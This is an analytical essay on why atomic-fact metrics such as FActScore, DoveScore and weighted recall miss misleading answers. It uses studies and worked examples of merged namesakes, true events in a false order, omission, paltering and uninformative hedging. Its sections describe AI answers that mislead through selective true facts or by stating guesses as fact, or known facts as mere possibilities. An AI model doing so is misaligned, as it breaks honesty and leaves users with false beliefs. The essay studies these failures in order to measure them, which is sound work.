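| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
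| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 |

When humans did the scoring, D-FActScore was about 16 points lower than FActScore for Llama and almost 9 points lower for Tulu, another open model. It also ranked Tulu above Llama, reversing their FActScore order. Llama often copied sentences from the passages, which earned it a high FActScore, but Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate. Llama's biographies drew on facts about 1.7 people on average and nearly always read as if they described one person. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person it found, so its D-FActScore was only 6 points lower than its FActScore.

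The automatic version measured smaller gaps, 9 points for Llama and 2 for ChatGPT, so it seems to miss some of the merging that people notice. But it ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, and its scores for individual biographies correlated with theirs at 0.75.

Models probably merge people less often in ordinary use than these gaps imply, because the researchers chose only ambiguous names. The models are also from 2023, and newer ones may distinguish namesakes better. Size alone did not help much, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored less than half a point higher than the 13-billion version on the automatic D-FActScore. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the models were trying to mislead anyone. The merged biographies look like careless research, but a reader who trusts them still ends up with false beliefs.

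### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from deliberately misleading texts. The name comes from film montage, in which an editor creates a new meaning by rearranging real scenes. In the paper's opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, Amy leaves him, and she then goes out with John. The misleading version reports the same true events but puts the outing before the violence, so that Amy appears to have provoked it.

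The researchers started from transcripts of television series and from literary texts, each with an accurate summary. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to turn each summary into four lies:

1. The model lists the events of the summary in chronological order.
2. A program shuffles the list.
3. The model writes a new summary one event at a time. At each step it must treat the next event as happening after everything written so far, without adding needless transitions.

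The shuffle follows a measure of disorder. Take every pair of events in the list and count the pairs that are now in the wrong order, which are called inversions. For n events:

disorder = inversions ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

A disorder of 0 means the original order and 1 means a complete reversal. The four lies have disorders of 0.80–0.90 ("easy"), 0.55–0.65 ("medium"), 0.30–0.40 ("hard") and 0.05–0.15 ("extreme"). Difficulty rises as disorder falls because a nearly correct order is harder to detect.

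The test has 1,303 instances. Each contains a source text averaging about 4,200 words, an accurate summary, four lies, and a paraphrase of each summary in another storytelling style, such as one with flashbacks. Annotators reviewed 200 of the lies and found that 96 to 100 percent of them, depending on the level, changed the meaning of the summary, and 98 to 100 percent kept the events intact.

Zheng and colleagues measured each metric by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accurate summary gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lie, with ties counting as half. A metric that cannot distinguish the two has an AUC of 50 percent.

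| AUC, percent | Easy | Extreme | Average of all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than chance at telling accurate summaries from false ones, even when the order of events was almost completely reversed. It gave both kinds high scores, which is correct for a method that only checks whether each event happened. GPT-4o mini, the same model used for FActScore, did 14 points better when it read the whole summary and judged its consistency with the source.

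The whole-text judges were GPT-4o mini and open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best models of 2026 are far more capable and might detect many more of the lies, so 64 percent shouldn't be taken as a limit on whole-text judging. FActScore's result is less likely to improve with a better model. If the splitter's claims leave out the order, even the strongest checker can't detect that the order is false.

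DoveScore, which the same researchers designed, adds the order of events to the score. It separates facts about events from descriptive facts that have no place in a sequence, and checks both kinds against the source. A language model then sorts the correct events twice, once by their chronology in the source and once by their order in the summary. The score combines four quantities:

- E: the share of event facts that are correct
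- D: the share of descriptive facts that are correct
- O: 1 minus the disorder between the two sorted lists
- w: the share of all facts that are event facts

DoveScore = w × E × O + (1 − w) × D

Suppose a Brandt ship capsized, investigators then found forged maintenance records, and the company then replaced its chief engineer. An answer puts the replacement first, which makes the new engineer look responsible for the forgery. It also mentions that the ship was the company's fifth. All four facts are correct, so E and D are both 1, and w is 0.75. Two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, so O is 1/3. The DoveScore is (0.75 × 1 × 1/3) + (0.25 × 1) = 0.50, whereas the FActScore would be 100 percent.

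DoveScore's average AUC is almost 15 points above FActScore's but only one point above the whole-text judge's, and at the extreme level it is slightly below the judge's. DoveScore's formula is part of the reason. A story of ten events has 45 pairs of events, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers O by only about 2 percentage points. If those events are the violence and the outing, the swap shifts the blame from Mike to Amy.

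### Implicature

When Amy's outing with John comes directly before Mike's violence, readers assume that one led to the other, even if the text doesn't say so. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of meaning implicature. A speaker conveys it without stating it, and listeners work it out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative, relevant and orderly.

Mary's reply to John about her former boyfriend Valentino's mononucleosis is an example. John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, because otherwise it would be strange to mention the illness. But Mary has not said so, and she could add "and I saw him last night" without contradicting herself.

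A speaker can cancel an implicature in this way, but not an entailment, which must be true if the statement is true. "All four of Brandt's ships passed inspection" entails that Brandt has ships, so nobody can accept the first claim and deny the second. A splitter looks for what a text states or entails, so a perfect one would extract Mary's claim about the illness but not John's false conclusion. The checker would then confirm Mary's claim and never receive John's conclusion.

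This makes implicature a different problem from the missing "because". If a sentence says Brandt cancelled its service because of a crew shortage, a better splitter could keep the causal claim. If two sentences merely place the shortage before the cancellation, they imply the cause without stating it. DecompScore would penalize a splitter for adding "the shortage caused the cancellation", because the text does not support that claim. A more faithful splitter is therefore more likely to leave the implicature out.

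MontageLie probably contains both stated and implied falsehoods. The model that wrote the lies had to present each event as later than the one before, so some lies may state a false order with words such as "then", while others only suggest it. Splitting a text into atomic facts tends to lose the false order in both cases.

True atomic claims don't guarantee that a text is faithful, even though every claim in a faithful text is true, and still less do they guarantee that a reader will draw true conclusions from it. Premise 3 therefore holds for the claims joined by "and" but fails for the account as people understand it. How often it fails in ordinary answers is unknown, because Chiang and Lee, like Zheng and colleagues, built their tests to make it fail.

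### What the repairs still cannot detect

D-FActScore corrects confusion about who a fact concerns, but it does not detect false links between facts. Chiang and Lee acknowledge this with a deliberately absurd example, in which the population of Tokyo is about 14 million because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts pass, and their study does not measure the false causal link.

DoveScore would miss some false causes too, because it measures order and not causation. Suppose Brandt hired a new captain, and a month later one of its ships capsized for an unrelated reason. An answer that reports both events in the correct order gets full marks, although many readers will blame the captain. DoveScore can also be too strict, because swapping two unrelated events lowers the score as much as swapping a cause and its effect, even if no reader would draw a false conclusion.

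Methods that add context mostly clarify what a claim refers to. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, that this does not settle the quantifier, time interval, population or measure that a claim needs before anyone can check it. "Accidents on Brandt ships have halved" has a clear subject, but it may be true per voyage and false per passenger, or true since 2021 and false since 2019. A checker may accept the claim because one reading is true, while the reader has another in mind. TriQua can record an interval or a cause as a qualifier, but only if the answer states one.

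ClaimDecomp, an earlier dataset described by Akhter and colleagues, breaks political claims into both literal and implied questions. Journalists' published explanations of why each claim was or wasn't true helped identify the implied questions by showing where the claim might mislead. A new answer comes with no such explanation, so a metric would have to predict which of many possible inferences a reader is likely to draw.

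People can sometimes tell when true claims form a false account. FActScore's human annotators were told to reject facts that were literally true but misleading, though they judged one fact at a time. A strong language model might also be able to tell if it reads the whole answer and has a full account of what happened. MontageLie's judges had such an account because the test supplied the complete source text. VeriScore's checker gets up to ten search results for each claim, and those results may confirm that a ship's captain was new and that the ship capsized, but not explain why it capsized.

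## Omission and selective emphasis

The argument that a high-scoring model is honest depends on premise 4, that what an answer leaves out does not matter. The biography of Mary I of England that Min and colleagues use to illustrate high precision with low recall is a counterexample. It opens with Mary as queen from July 1553 and names her parents, Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon. It then covers the annulment of their marriage, Mary's exclusion from the line of succession, and the accession of her half-brother Edward VI in 1547. It ends with Mary living with the humiliation of being declared illegitimate, and never explains how she returned to the succession and became queen.

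An attentive reader can at least notice this gap and ask about it, because the first sentence says Mary took the throne and the later ones say she was excluded from it. The four reassuring facts in the ferry answer are consistent with each other, and nothing in them suggests a fifth ship. Premise 4 fails in both cases, but the ferry answer raises much more doubt about honesty.

### Brevity, gaps, slant and paltering

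Every answer omits something, and most omissions are harmless. The differences are easiest to see in answers about the same company:

- **Innocent brevity.** Someone asks what year Brandt Ferries began its services, and the model replies "1974". It doesn't mention the capsizing, which has no bearing on the question.
- **Poor coverage.** Someone asks whether Brandt is safe, and the model describes the lifeboats and the latest inspection. It has no information about the capsizing, or about the new safety team that Brandt hired afterwards. The answer lacks facts that the passenger needs, but the missing facts don't all point the same way.
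- **Selective emphasis.** The model includes every favourable fact and leaves out the unfavourable ones, or mentions the capsizing in half a sentence after three paragraphs of praise. It may have no aim in doing so. If most of what it learned about Brandt came from press releases, it could reproduce their slant.
- **Paltering.** The model can describe the capsizing when someone asks about it, but chooses the four favourable facts to reassure the passenger.

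Someone who knows the facts and the question can recognise brevity, poor coverage and slant by reading the answer. To establish paltering, they also need evidence of the model's beliefs and goals. An atomic-fact metric doesn't have access to the omitted facts or the model's beliefs, so answers of all four kinds can score 100 percent.

Emphasis is harder to measure than omission. A list of extracted claims doesn't record how much space each one took up or where it appeared. If an answer mentions a ship's capsizing only in a subordinate clause at the end, even a metric that checks for missing facts will count it as present.

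### Ten true claims about a fund

Suppose someone asks a model whether to put their retirement savings into the Larkfield Income Fund, a hypothetical fund. The model replies with ten true claims: the fund's return for each year from 2016 to 2025. The reference source supports all ten, so precision is 1.0. F1@10, which combines precision with a recall term that reaches 1 at ten supported claims, is also 1.0.

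The answer could instead replace the return for 2016 with the fund's main risk, which is that it has lent 80 percent of its money to a single property developer. The source supports this claim too, so both scores stay at 1.0. But the original answer reads like a recommendation, while the revised one would lead a cautious saver to avoid the fund.

The scores stay the same when one supported claim replaces another, because they depend only on the number of claims, the number of supported claims and the fixed target K. Ten supported claims about the fund's office furniture would also score 1.0. Better fact-checking would not help, because the problem comes from counting every fact equally. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against filed data with a logic solver and accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims. It could confirm all ten returns without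 error, but checking them would not involve the property developer.

Including a warning can even lower a response's expected score. A fund's annual returns are easy to look up, but its main risk may appear only deep in a prospectus. If the checker has a 20 percent chance of missing that evidence, replacing one of ten supported claims about returns with the risk lowers the expected F1@10 from 1.0 to 0.98. Adding the risk as an eleventh claim could also lower the score, and cannot raise it because it is already at its maximum.

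### Paltering between people

Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser discuss this kind of deception in their 2009 essay *Paltering*. They use the word broadly to cover slanting and exaggeration as well as misleading with literal truths. They argue that paltering can harm its targets as much as lying, and that it is probably more common because palterers are harder to catch and punish. The essay is a conceptual argument, not an experiment.

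In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied paltering, the active use of true statements to mislead, in two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation. They distinguished it from making false statements and from passively failing to mention something. In one pilot study, more than half of a group of executives on a negotiation course said they had paltered in some or most of their negotiations. Many negotiators preferred paltering to lying outright. Those who paltered were likely to gain more from a deal than those who told the truth, but they risked deadlock and damage to their reputation.

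Palterers defended their conduct by pointing out that their statements were true, while their targets focused on the false impression those statements created. A precision score measures only whether the statements are true. The targets also thought paltering was especially unethical in reply to a direct question, and most people who consult a chatbot are asking one.

These findings concern people with something to gain, and some rely on self-reports. They are good evidence that true statements can mislead and that people resent being misled this way, but they are not evidence that language models palter. *Machine Bullshit* addresses that question with experiments.

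### Whether misleading is better than lying

Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) argues that, apart from special settings, misleading someone with true statements is not morally better than lying, although a person's preference for one over the other may reveal something about their character. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a peanut allergy, and cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in the food, he says he did not, which is literally true but seems no better than a lie. If Saul is right, a model with a high precision score may still mislead in ways that are no better than lying.

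Jonathan Webber replied in 2013 that lying damages trust more than misleading does. People who discover that a speaker has misled them can no longer rely on what that speaker implies, but they can still rely on what the speaker asserts. A liar loses credibility on both counts. Clea Rees argued the reverse in 2014. A misleading speaker exploits more of the listener's trust, because the listener has to assume that the speaker is being cooperative to reach the false conclusion.

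Webber's argument is the best defence of treating factual precision as evidence of at least a limited kind of honesty. If a model's assertions are reliable, a passenger can ask it directly whether a Brandt ship has ever capsized and trust the reply. But the ferry answer gives the passenger no reason to suspect anything, so they may not know to ask. A palter that keeps someone from asking the right question before they board can be as dangerous to them as a lie.

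### Recall against a reference list

The obvious way to measure omission is to list the facts that an answer should contain and count how many it covers. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for a set of 1,096 questions called FactRBench. For 649 questions from real conversations with chatbots, they collected answers from four leading models of the time and used the claims that web evidence supported as reference facts. The other 447 questions came from Reddit forums such as r/AskHistorians, and their reference facts came from highly rated human answers.

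| Percent | Precision, all questions | Recall, all questions | Recall, chatbot questions | Recall, Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 52.4 | 77.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.0 | 49.0 | 70.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.8 | 44.1 | 62.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 | 37.3 | 54.3 | 12.7 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B have almost the same precision, but GPT-4o's recall is eight points higher. Part of that lead may be artificial, because GPT-4o was one of the models that supplied reference facts for the chatbot questions. On the Reddit questions, where it had no such advantage, Qwen2.5 was slightly ahead.

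All the models have far lower recall on the Reddit questions, which Liu and colleagues think is because people's answers vary much more than models' answers. The list for a Reddit question includes whatever several people chose to mention, and every item has equal weight, so a recall of 16.5 percent doesn't mean that GPT-4o omitted five-sixths of what the questioner needed. Lists compiled from models' answers can instead leave out important facts. If none of the four models mentioned the capsizing, an answer that omitted it would not lose any recall.

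Reference lists can still reveal failures that precision misses. One FactRBench question is why English is not the official language of the United States. The question predates the March 2025 executive order that made English official. Llama 3.1 70B replied that English is the de facto language but has no official federal status, without giving a reason. The reply had a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 33.7 percent, and even that recall seems too high for a reply that didn't answer the question.

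A fixed list works only for questions that somebody has prepared in advance. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) tests three methods that instead compare an answer with background texts, which may come from a search engine. The first splits the answer and the texts into atomic claims and looks for claims in the texts that the answer doesn't entail. The second derives questions from the texts and compares the replies that each source supports. The third asks a language model to list what the answer covers and what it omits.

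The researchers checked 50 outputs from each method by hand. The claim-by-claim method was fully correct in 48 percent of cases, the question method in 66 percent, and the direct request in 88 percent. They suggest that the claim-by-claim method did worst because it compares isolated claims without their context. The samples came from a dataset of conflicting passages, where an answer might give only one side of a conflict. This makes it a fair test of one-sidedness, but probably an easy one, since the passages state the omitted side explicitly.

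The scores depend on the method. In answers to 500 Reddit questions, the model gpt-oss-120b covered 71 percent of the relevant facts according to the question method and 83 percent according to the direct request. Both methods also rely on the background texts containing everything important. If the texts include a false rumour, an answer loses marks for leaving it out.

### Weighting facts by importance

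A reference list solves the fund problem only if some facts count more than others. Suppose the list has eleven facts: the ten annual returns and the risk. The original and revised answers each cover ten of them, so both have a recall of 0.91.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, add weights. A language model rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (r), meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience (s), meaning how central it is. The highest salience rating is for facts whose absence would seriously harm the answer. With equal emphasis on the two ratings:

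- importance = (r − 1)/4 + (s − 1)/4
- weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts ÷ total importance of all the reference facts

Suppose the rating model gives the fund's risk 5 for relevance and 5 for salience, so its importance is 2. It gives each annual return 3 for relevance and 2 for salience, so each has an importance of 0.75. The total importance is 9.5, of which the original answer covers 7.5 and the revised answer covers 8.75.

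| Measure | Ten returns | Nine returns and the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1@10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall, equal weights | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Recall, importance weights | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The weights rank the answers correctly, but the one that conceals the main risk still scores 0.79 because ten minor facts together outweigh one essential fact.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, avoid this by looking only at facts that a language model labels "vital". To test the approach, they had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then make two altered versions of each answer, one that omits the most important information and one that falsifies it. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for example, the version with the omission drops the sentence that identifies him as Apache and keeps the rest,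 about his leadership and his resistance to military campaigns.

The table shows the results for questions with a single correct answer.

| Percent | Original answer | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, vital facts only | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers missing at least one vital fact | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

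Removing the information the question asked for raised the average FActScore very slightly, while recall of vital facts fell by almost half. Limiting precision to vital claims helped to detect falsehoods but not omissions, because a missing fact is not among the answer's claims and so cannot be weighted. Importance weights can reveal an omission only when they are applied to a reference list of facts.

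The averages differ clearly, but the difference would be hard to use on a single answer. A rule that flags any answer missing a vital fact would flag 68 percent of the answers with the key information removed and 54 percent of the intact ones. For open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography, the figures were 91 and 87 percent. Those questions had about ten vital facts each, against three for the single-answer questions, so nearly every answer missed something. The omissions were also fairly crude. The altered answers to single-answer questions had about a quarter fewer claims than the originals, whereas a skilled palterer could replace one fact with others.

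Jafari and colleagues found that models were relatively good at including the few most important facts and less reliable on the rest. If that holds generally, most omissions in ordinary answers are of minor facts, which would make premise 4 less risky in practice. But the evidence is weak. Biographies by the six models they tested had precision between 6 and 14 percent, far below the figures in most other studies, so the material retrieved to check them was probably thin. The paper also makes the broader claim that models do much better on precision than on recall, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision.

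A language model also decided which facts were important, and it may overlook the same facts as the tested models. *MAD-Fact* (2025) relies on models too, giving a fact more weight the more often a group of expert models mentions it, so a risk that none of them mentions would get no weight.

### Detecting half-truths

Professional fact-checkers already count omissions against a statement. According to the definitions of PolitiFact's ratings in *MPCG* (2025), a study of how misinformation evolves, a statement is "True" only if it is accurate and nothing significant is missing. A "Half True" statement leaves out important details or takes things out of context. A "Barely True" statement, which is rated lower, contains some truth but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression. The ferry answer would probably be rated "Barely True", even though each of its sentences would pass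 if an atomic-fact metric judged them separately.

Some researchers have tried to automate such judgments for news. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OmiGraph, which finds earlier articles on the same topic and prompts a language model to infer why the news item being checked leaves out information found in those articles. The reason might be ordinary summarising or an attempt to downplay someone's political motives, a distinction that few methods try to draw so directly.

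In *Latent Causal Void*, Li, Jian and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model describe each missing fact in a short phrase. In their case study, a news item presents a mayor's speech as the cause of street protests but omits the earlier budget crisis and stalled union negotiations, which other coverage reports. A classifier then uses the phrases and the texts to decide whether the item is real news or misinformation.

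The score for this task is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for real news and misinformation. The method reached 0.786 on English items and 0.887 on Chinese ones. When the researchers removed the other coverage, the scores fell to 0.742 and 0.844, so most of the performance came from the item's own text, and comparing it with other coverage added about four points.

The test labels indicate only whether an item is misinformation, not what it omits. A correct verdict therefore doesn't confirm that the model identified the right missing fact, and OmiGraph's inferences about motive are also hard to verify from these labels. The English results also appear to contain an error. The reported accuracy of 80.8 percent is higher than the F1 for either class. This is mathematically impossible in a single two-class test, and averaging three runs as similar as these could hardly produce it.

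*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading messages in public debate, found that language models given only a claim and its context could often work out how readers were likely to interpret the message and what its author was trying to do. They were considerably less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information. Atomic-fact metrics share this more basic limit because they search for evidence about the claims in the answer. For example, a search for "all four Brandt ships passed inspection" may never turn up the fifth ship.

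### What this reader needed to know

All of these measures need a person or a model to decide what an answer should have contained. Dejl and colleagues concede that it is practically impossible to draw up a definitive set of facts for an answer. Liu and colleagues excluded questions such as "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?", which could have many legitimate answers. Wanner and colleagues leave open where numerical weights should come from, but suggest that the weights may depend on users' preferences and the type of question.

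In the fund example, that decision can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the person had asked only for the fund's return in each year from 2016 to 2025. The rating model might now give each return 5 for both relevance and salience, and give the risk 2 for both. Weighted recall would be 0.98 for the original answer and 0.90 for the revised one, even though the facts about the fund have not changed. A critic could conclude that a recall score measures the evaluator's opinion of what matters, and that calling an omission dishonest merely expresses a preference for a different answer.

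This objection overreaches. The ratings changed because the question changed, not because of the evaluator's opinion. Someone who asks whether a ferry company is safe has indicated that fatal accidents matter more than founding dates. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the paper behind Claimify, treats context missing from a single claim as a problem only if including it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. An evaluator can extend this test to whole answers by asking whether adding a fact would change what a reasonable person with that question would conclude or do. By this test, omitting the capsizing is a problem but omitting Brandt's founding year is not.

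Higher stakes are a reason to include facts that are less likely to change the reader's mind. A saver would want to know about even a small chance of losing a pension, but someone choosing a café doesn't need a list of minor risks. An evaluator can apply this standard without a complete list of relevant facts, because one omitted fact that would have changed the decision is enough to show that the answer was inadequate.

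The reply works best for narrow questions with serious consequences, where people would mostly agree on what was missing. It is weaker for a request such as "Tell me about Brandt Ferries", which might come from a passenger, a shareholder or a historian. The results for vital facts fit this pattern, since the removal of key information was much easier to detect in responses to single-answer questions than in biographies. When the purpose is unclear and the stakes may be high, a model could ask what the person wants to know, or mention the capsizing anyway, which takes only one sentence.

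A good standard of relevance would therefore show that the ferry answer left out information the passenger needed. It would not show whether the model was dishonest, because a model that had never learned of the capsizing would get the same recall score as one that concealed it.

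## Hedged claims and expressed uncertainty

How strongly an answer asserts its claims matters to readers, contrary to premise 5. The "probably" in "Brandt's ships probably carry enough lifeboats" gives passengers a reason to check that they would not have without it. A speaker can also mislead through confidence alone, by stating a guess as a fact or a known fact as a possibility. If a model has learned about the capsizing but outputs "there may have been an incident," its answer contains nothing false but misrepresents what it has learned.

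An atomic-fact metric can take account of a hedge only if the hedge survives extraction and the checker has some way to judge it.

### What extractors do with a hedge

Suppose a model writes a biography of Marta Brandt, the invented founder of Brandt Ferries, that includes the sentence "She was probably born in 1950." An extractor can do one of three things with it:

- **Strip the hedge.** The claim becomes "Marta Brandt was born in 1950", and the checker looks for the year.
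- **Keep the hedge.** The claim remains "Marta Brandt was probably born in 1950", and the checker has to decide what would count as evidence for "probably".
- **Discard the sentence.** There is no claim to check, so the sentence has no effect on precision.

The published prompts rarely settle which of these will happen. VeriScore's instructions exclude "hypotheticals (e.g., 'would be' or subjunctive)", but they have no rule for "probably" or "I think". One of their worked examples says that basketball history "might have been different" if Kevin Garnett had played for another team, and the sample answer omits that part. But that is speculation about something that never happened, whereas Marta Brandt's birth is a real event whose date is uncertain. An extractor that followed the instructions literally would keep the claim about her birth, with or without the "probably". If the sentence said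 she "may have been" born in 1950, an extraction model might treat it as a hypothetical and drop it.

Song and colleagues trained a small open model to replace GPT-4 as VeriScore's extractor. They found that it sometimes misses small words, which makes the extracted claims less specific. They don't say whether those words included hedges, but most hedges are short, so the model may miss them too.

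FActScore and SAFE extract hypotheticals along with everything else, so neither is likely to discard the sentence about Marta Brandt. Since both aim for atomic facts, they may well reduce it to "She was born in 1950", but the extraction model could also keep the "probably".

A more recent prompt should preserve hedges such as "probably". *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs its extractor to take each claim "exactly as it is written in the answer" and not to fix, rephrase or interpret anything. This is meant to stop the extractor from silently correcting a false or contradictory statement before the checker sees it.

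TriQua could in principle record a hedge as a qualifier. Liu and colleagues list no type of qualifier specifically for certainty, but an extractor might file a hedge under "annotations", which cover constraints and attributes.

Discarding can remove a whole answer. *MedScore* (2025), a study of factuality metrics for medical advice, found that VeriScore extracted no claims from 44 of 300 medical answers, although nearly every such answer contains some checkable medical information. The study does not attribute this to hedging, and VeriScore's rule against extracting advice may explain much of it. A reader could not tell from the average score that these answers went unchecked.

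If the hedge is kept, the checker has to decide how to treat it. If the reference source gives 1950, "probably born in 1950" should pass. If the source gives 1951, a strict checker would reject the claim, but a lenient one might accept it because 1950 was a sensible estimate. People have trouble with such words too. Song and colleagues examined why their annotators had disagreed about some verdicts and found that one cause was a claim that used "can" where the evidence used "could".

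### Six facts and four guesses

An example shows how much these choices affect the score. Suppose the biography of Marta Brandt contains ten claims. The model can reliably recall six of them, all true. It guesses the other four (her birth year, home town, first job and number of children), and each guess has a 50% chance of being right. The reference source correctly settles whether each claim is true.

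If the metric checks all ten claims without their hedges, the expected number of supported claims is 6 + (4 × 0.5) = 8, so expected precision is 0.8. The table compares this with the other possibilities and gives F1@10, which also accounts for completeness.

| What happens to the four guesses | Expected precision | Expected F1@10 |
|---|---|---|
| The model states them flatly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The model hedges, and the extractor strips the hedges | 0.80 | 0.80 |
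| The model writes "may have been", and the checker accepts it every time | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The model hedges, and the extractor discards those sentences | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The model leaves the guesses out | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The first two rows contradict premise 5 most directly. One model presents guesses as fact and the other labels them as guesses, yet both get the same precision score. A developer who chose between them by that score would have no reason to prefer the second.

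If the checker accepts every claim hedged with "may have been", a model that honestly hedges its guesses scores higher, but so would a model that put "may" in front of four invented claims. If the extractor discards hedged sentences, precision rises to 1.0, but F1@10 falls below the score for stating the guesses as fact, because the model gets no credit for the guesses that were right. Deleting "probably" from an answer would therefore raise its expected F1@10.

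### Informative hedges, weasel words and uniform hedging

Hedges are useful if they distinguish the claims the model is sure of from the ones it is not. In the biography, useful hedges would mark all four guesses and none of the six known facts. A reader who needed Marta Brandt's birth year would then know to look it up.

The model could instead hedge uniformly by saying that it is "about 80 percent sure" of every claim. Eight of the ten are right on average, so the figure is accurate for the biography as a whole, but it doesn't help the reader decide which claims to check. The blanket warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes" has the same weakness.

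A weasel word makes a statement so weak that hardly anything could refute it. "Some consider Marta Brandt to be possibly the most important figure in island transport" is hard to prove wrong, but it still suggests that she is important. The same word can be a weasel word or an informative hedge. "May" is informative if the model would have left it out when it was sure, but a weasel word if the model would have written it regardless.

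An evaluator therefore can't tell from a single answer which kind of hedge it contains. That requires knowing how confident the model was in each claim, which is not in the answer or the reference source.

### Hallucination as confident error

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the fullest case for measuring hedges. It proposes reserving "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning false information without an appropriate qualification. On this definition, "She was born in 1950" is a hallucination if the year is wrong, but "She may have been born in 1950, though I'm not sure" is not. The argument concerns short factual questions with clear answers and expressly sets long-form generation aside, so applying it to biographies extends it beyond its stated scope.

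A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 60 percent of the answers it gives with 60 percent confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well that confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that assigns 60 percent to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Hedging every claim equally can likewise be calibrated, but it doesn't show readers which claims are more likely to be wrong.

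Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, another name for the AUC in the MontageLie results. Here it measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and guessing again gives 0.5. Yona and colleagues report that published values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. For biographies, the task most relevant to FActScore, one study found only 0.68 to 0.72 with GPT-4o mini.

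If discrimination is this weak, a model can avoid errors only by withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They gave the correct answers somewhat higher confidence than the wrong ones, in a pattern modelled on real systems, and adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. The AUROC was 0.71. To cut errors from 25 percent of all questions to 5 percent, the simulated model had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers.

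A model that answers 100 questions starts with 75 right and 25 wrong. After it has declined enough questions to leave only 5 wrong answers, it has about 36 right ones, so roughly one in eight of its remaining answers is wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model would withhold about 28 percent of its correct answers. Withholding less than 5 percent would require an AUROC of at least 0.95, which is higher than any value Yona and colleagues found for questions that depend on knowledge.

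According to Yona and colleagues, developers are usually unwilling to accept this loss, so their models answer and sometimes hallucinate. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, most leading models declined few questions and made many errors. The models with fewer errors declined far more often.

Yona and colleagues propose that models answer and express their uncertainty. If a model has 60 percent confidence in each of a group of answers, and 60 percent of them are right, it can eliminate the errors only by withholding the whole group. If it can hedge, it can offer them all as possibilities, and the reader still gets the correct ones, with a warning to check. They compare this to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes a diagnosis from a hypothesis.

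The proposal depends on what Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty, which means hedging that matches the model's own confidence in each claim. They think this is achievable even if a model cannot perfectly tell its true answers from its false ones, because whether it would give the same answer again is a fact about the model itself. They describe faithful uncertainty as a form of honesty.

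Parts of this argument are conjecture. Yona and colleagues do not prove that discrimination has a ceiling, and they acknowledge the opposing view that models store a usable representation of the truth and researchers just need better methods to read it. They doubt this because probes, small classifiers trained to detect truth in a model's internal activity, have generalised poorly to new kinds of question. The case for hedging holds either way, because better discrimination would reduce the number of claims that need hedges but not eliminate them.

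The new definition also lets a model avoid hallucinations without becoming more accurate, because a model that added "possibly" to every sentence would never make a confident error. Yona and colleagues rule this out by requiring that hedges match the model's confidence, so their definition needs a way to measure both.

### Measuring faithful uncertainty

Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva proposed such a measure in 2024. It compares two quantities for each claim A in an answer.

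Confidence is how consistently the model stands by the claim. An evaluator asks the model the same question k more times and counts the new answers that contradict A:

confidence(A) = 1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ k)

If a model gives 1950 as Marta Brandt's birth year and then a different year in 5 of 10 further answers, its confidence in 1950 is 0.5. An answer like "I think it was 1950" doesn't contradict the claim, so it doesn't lower the confidence.

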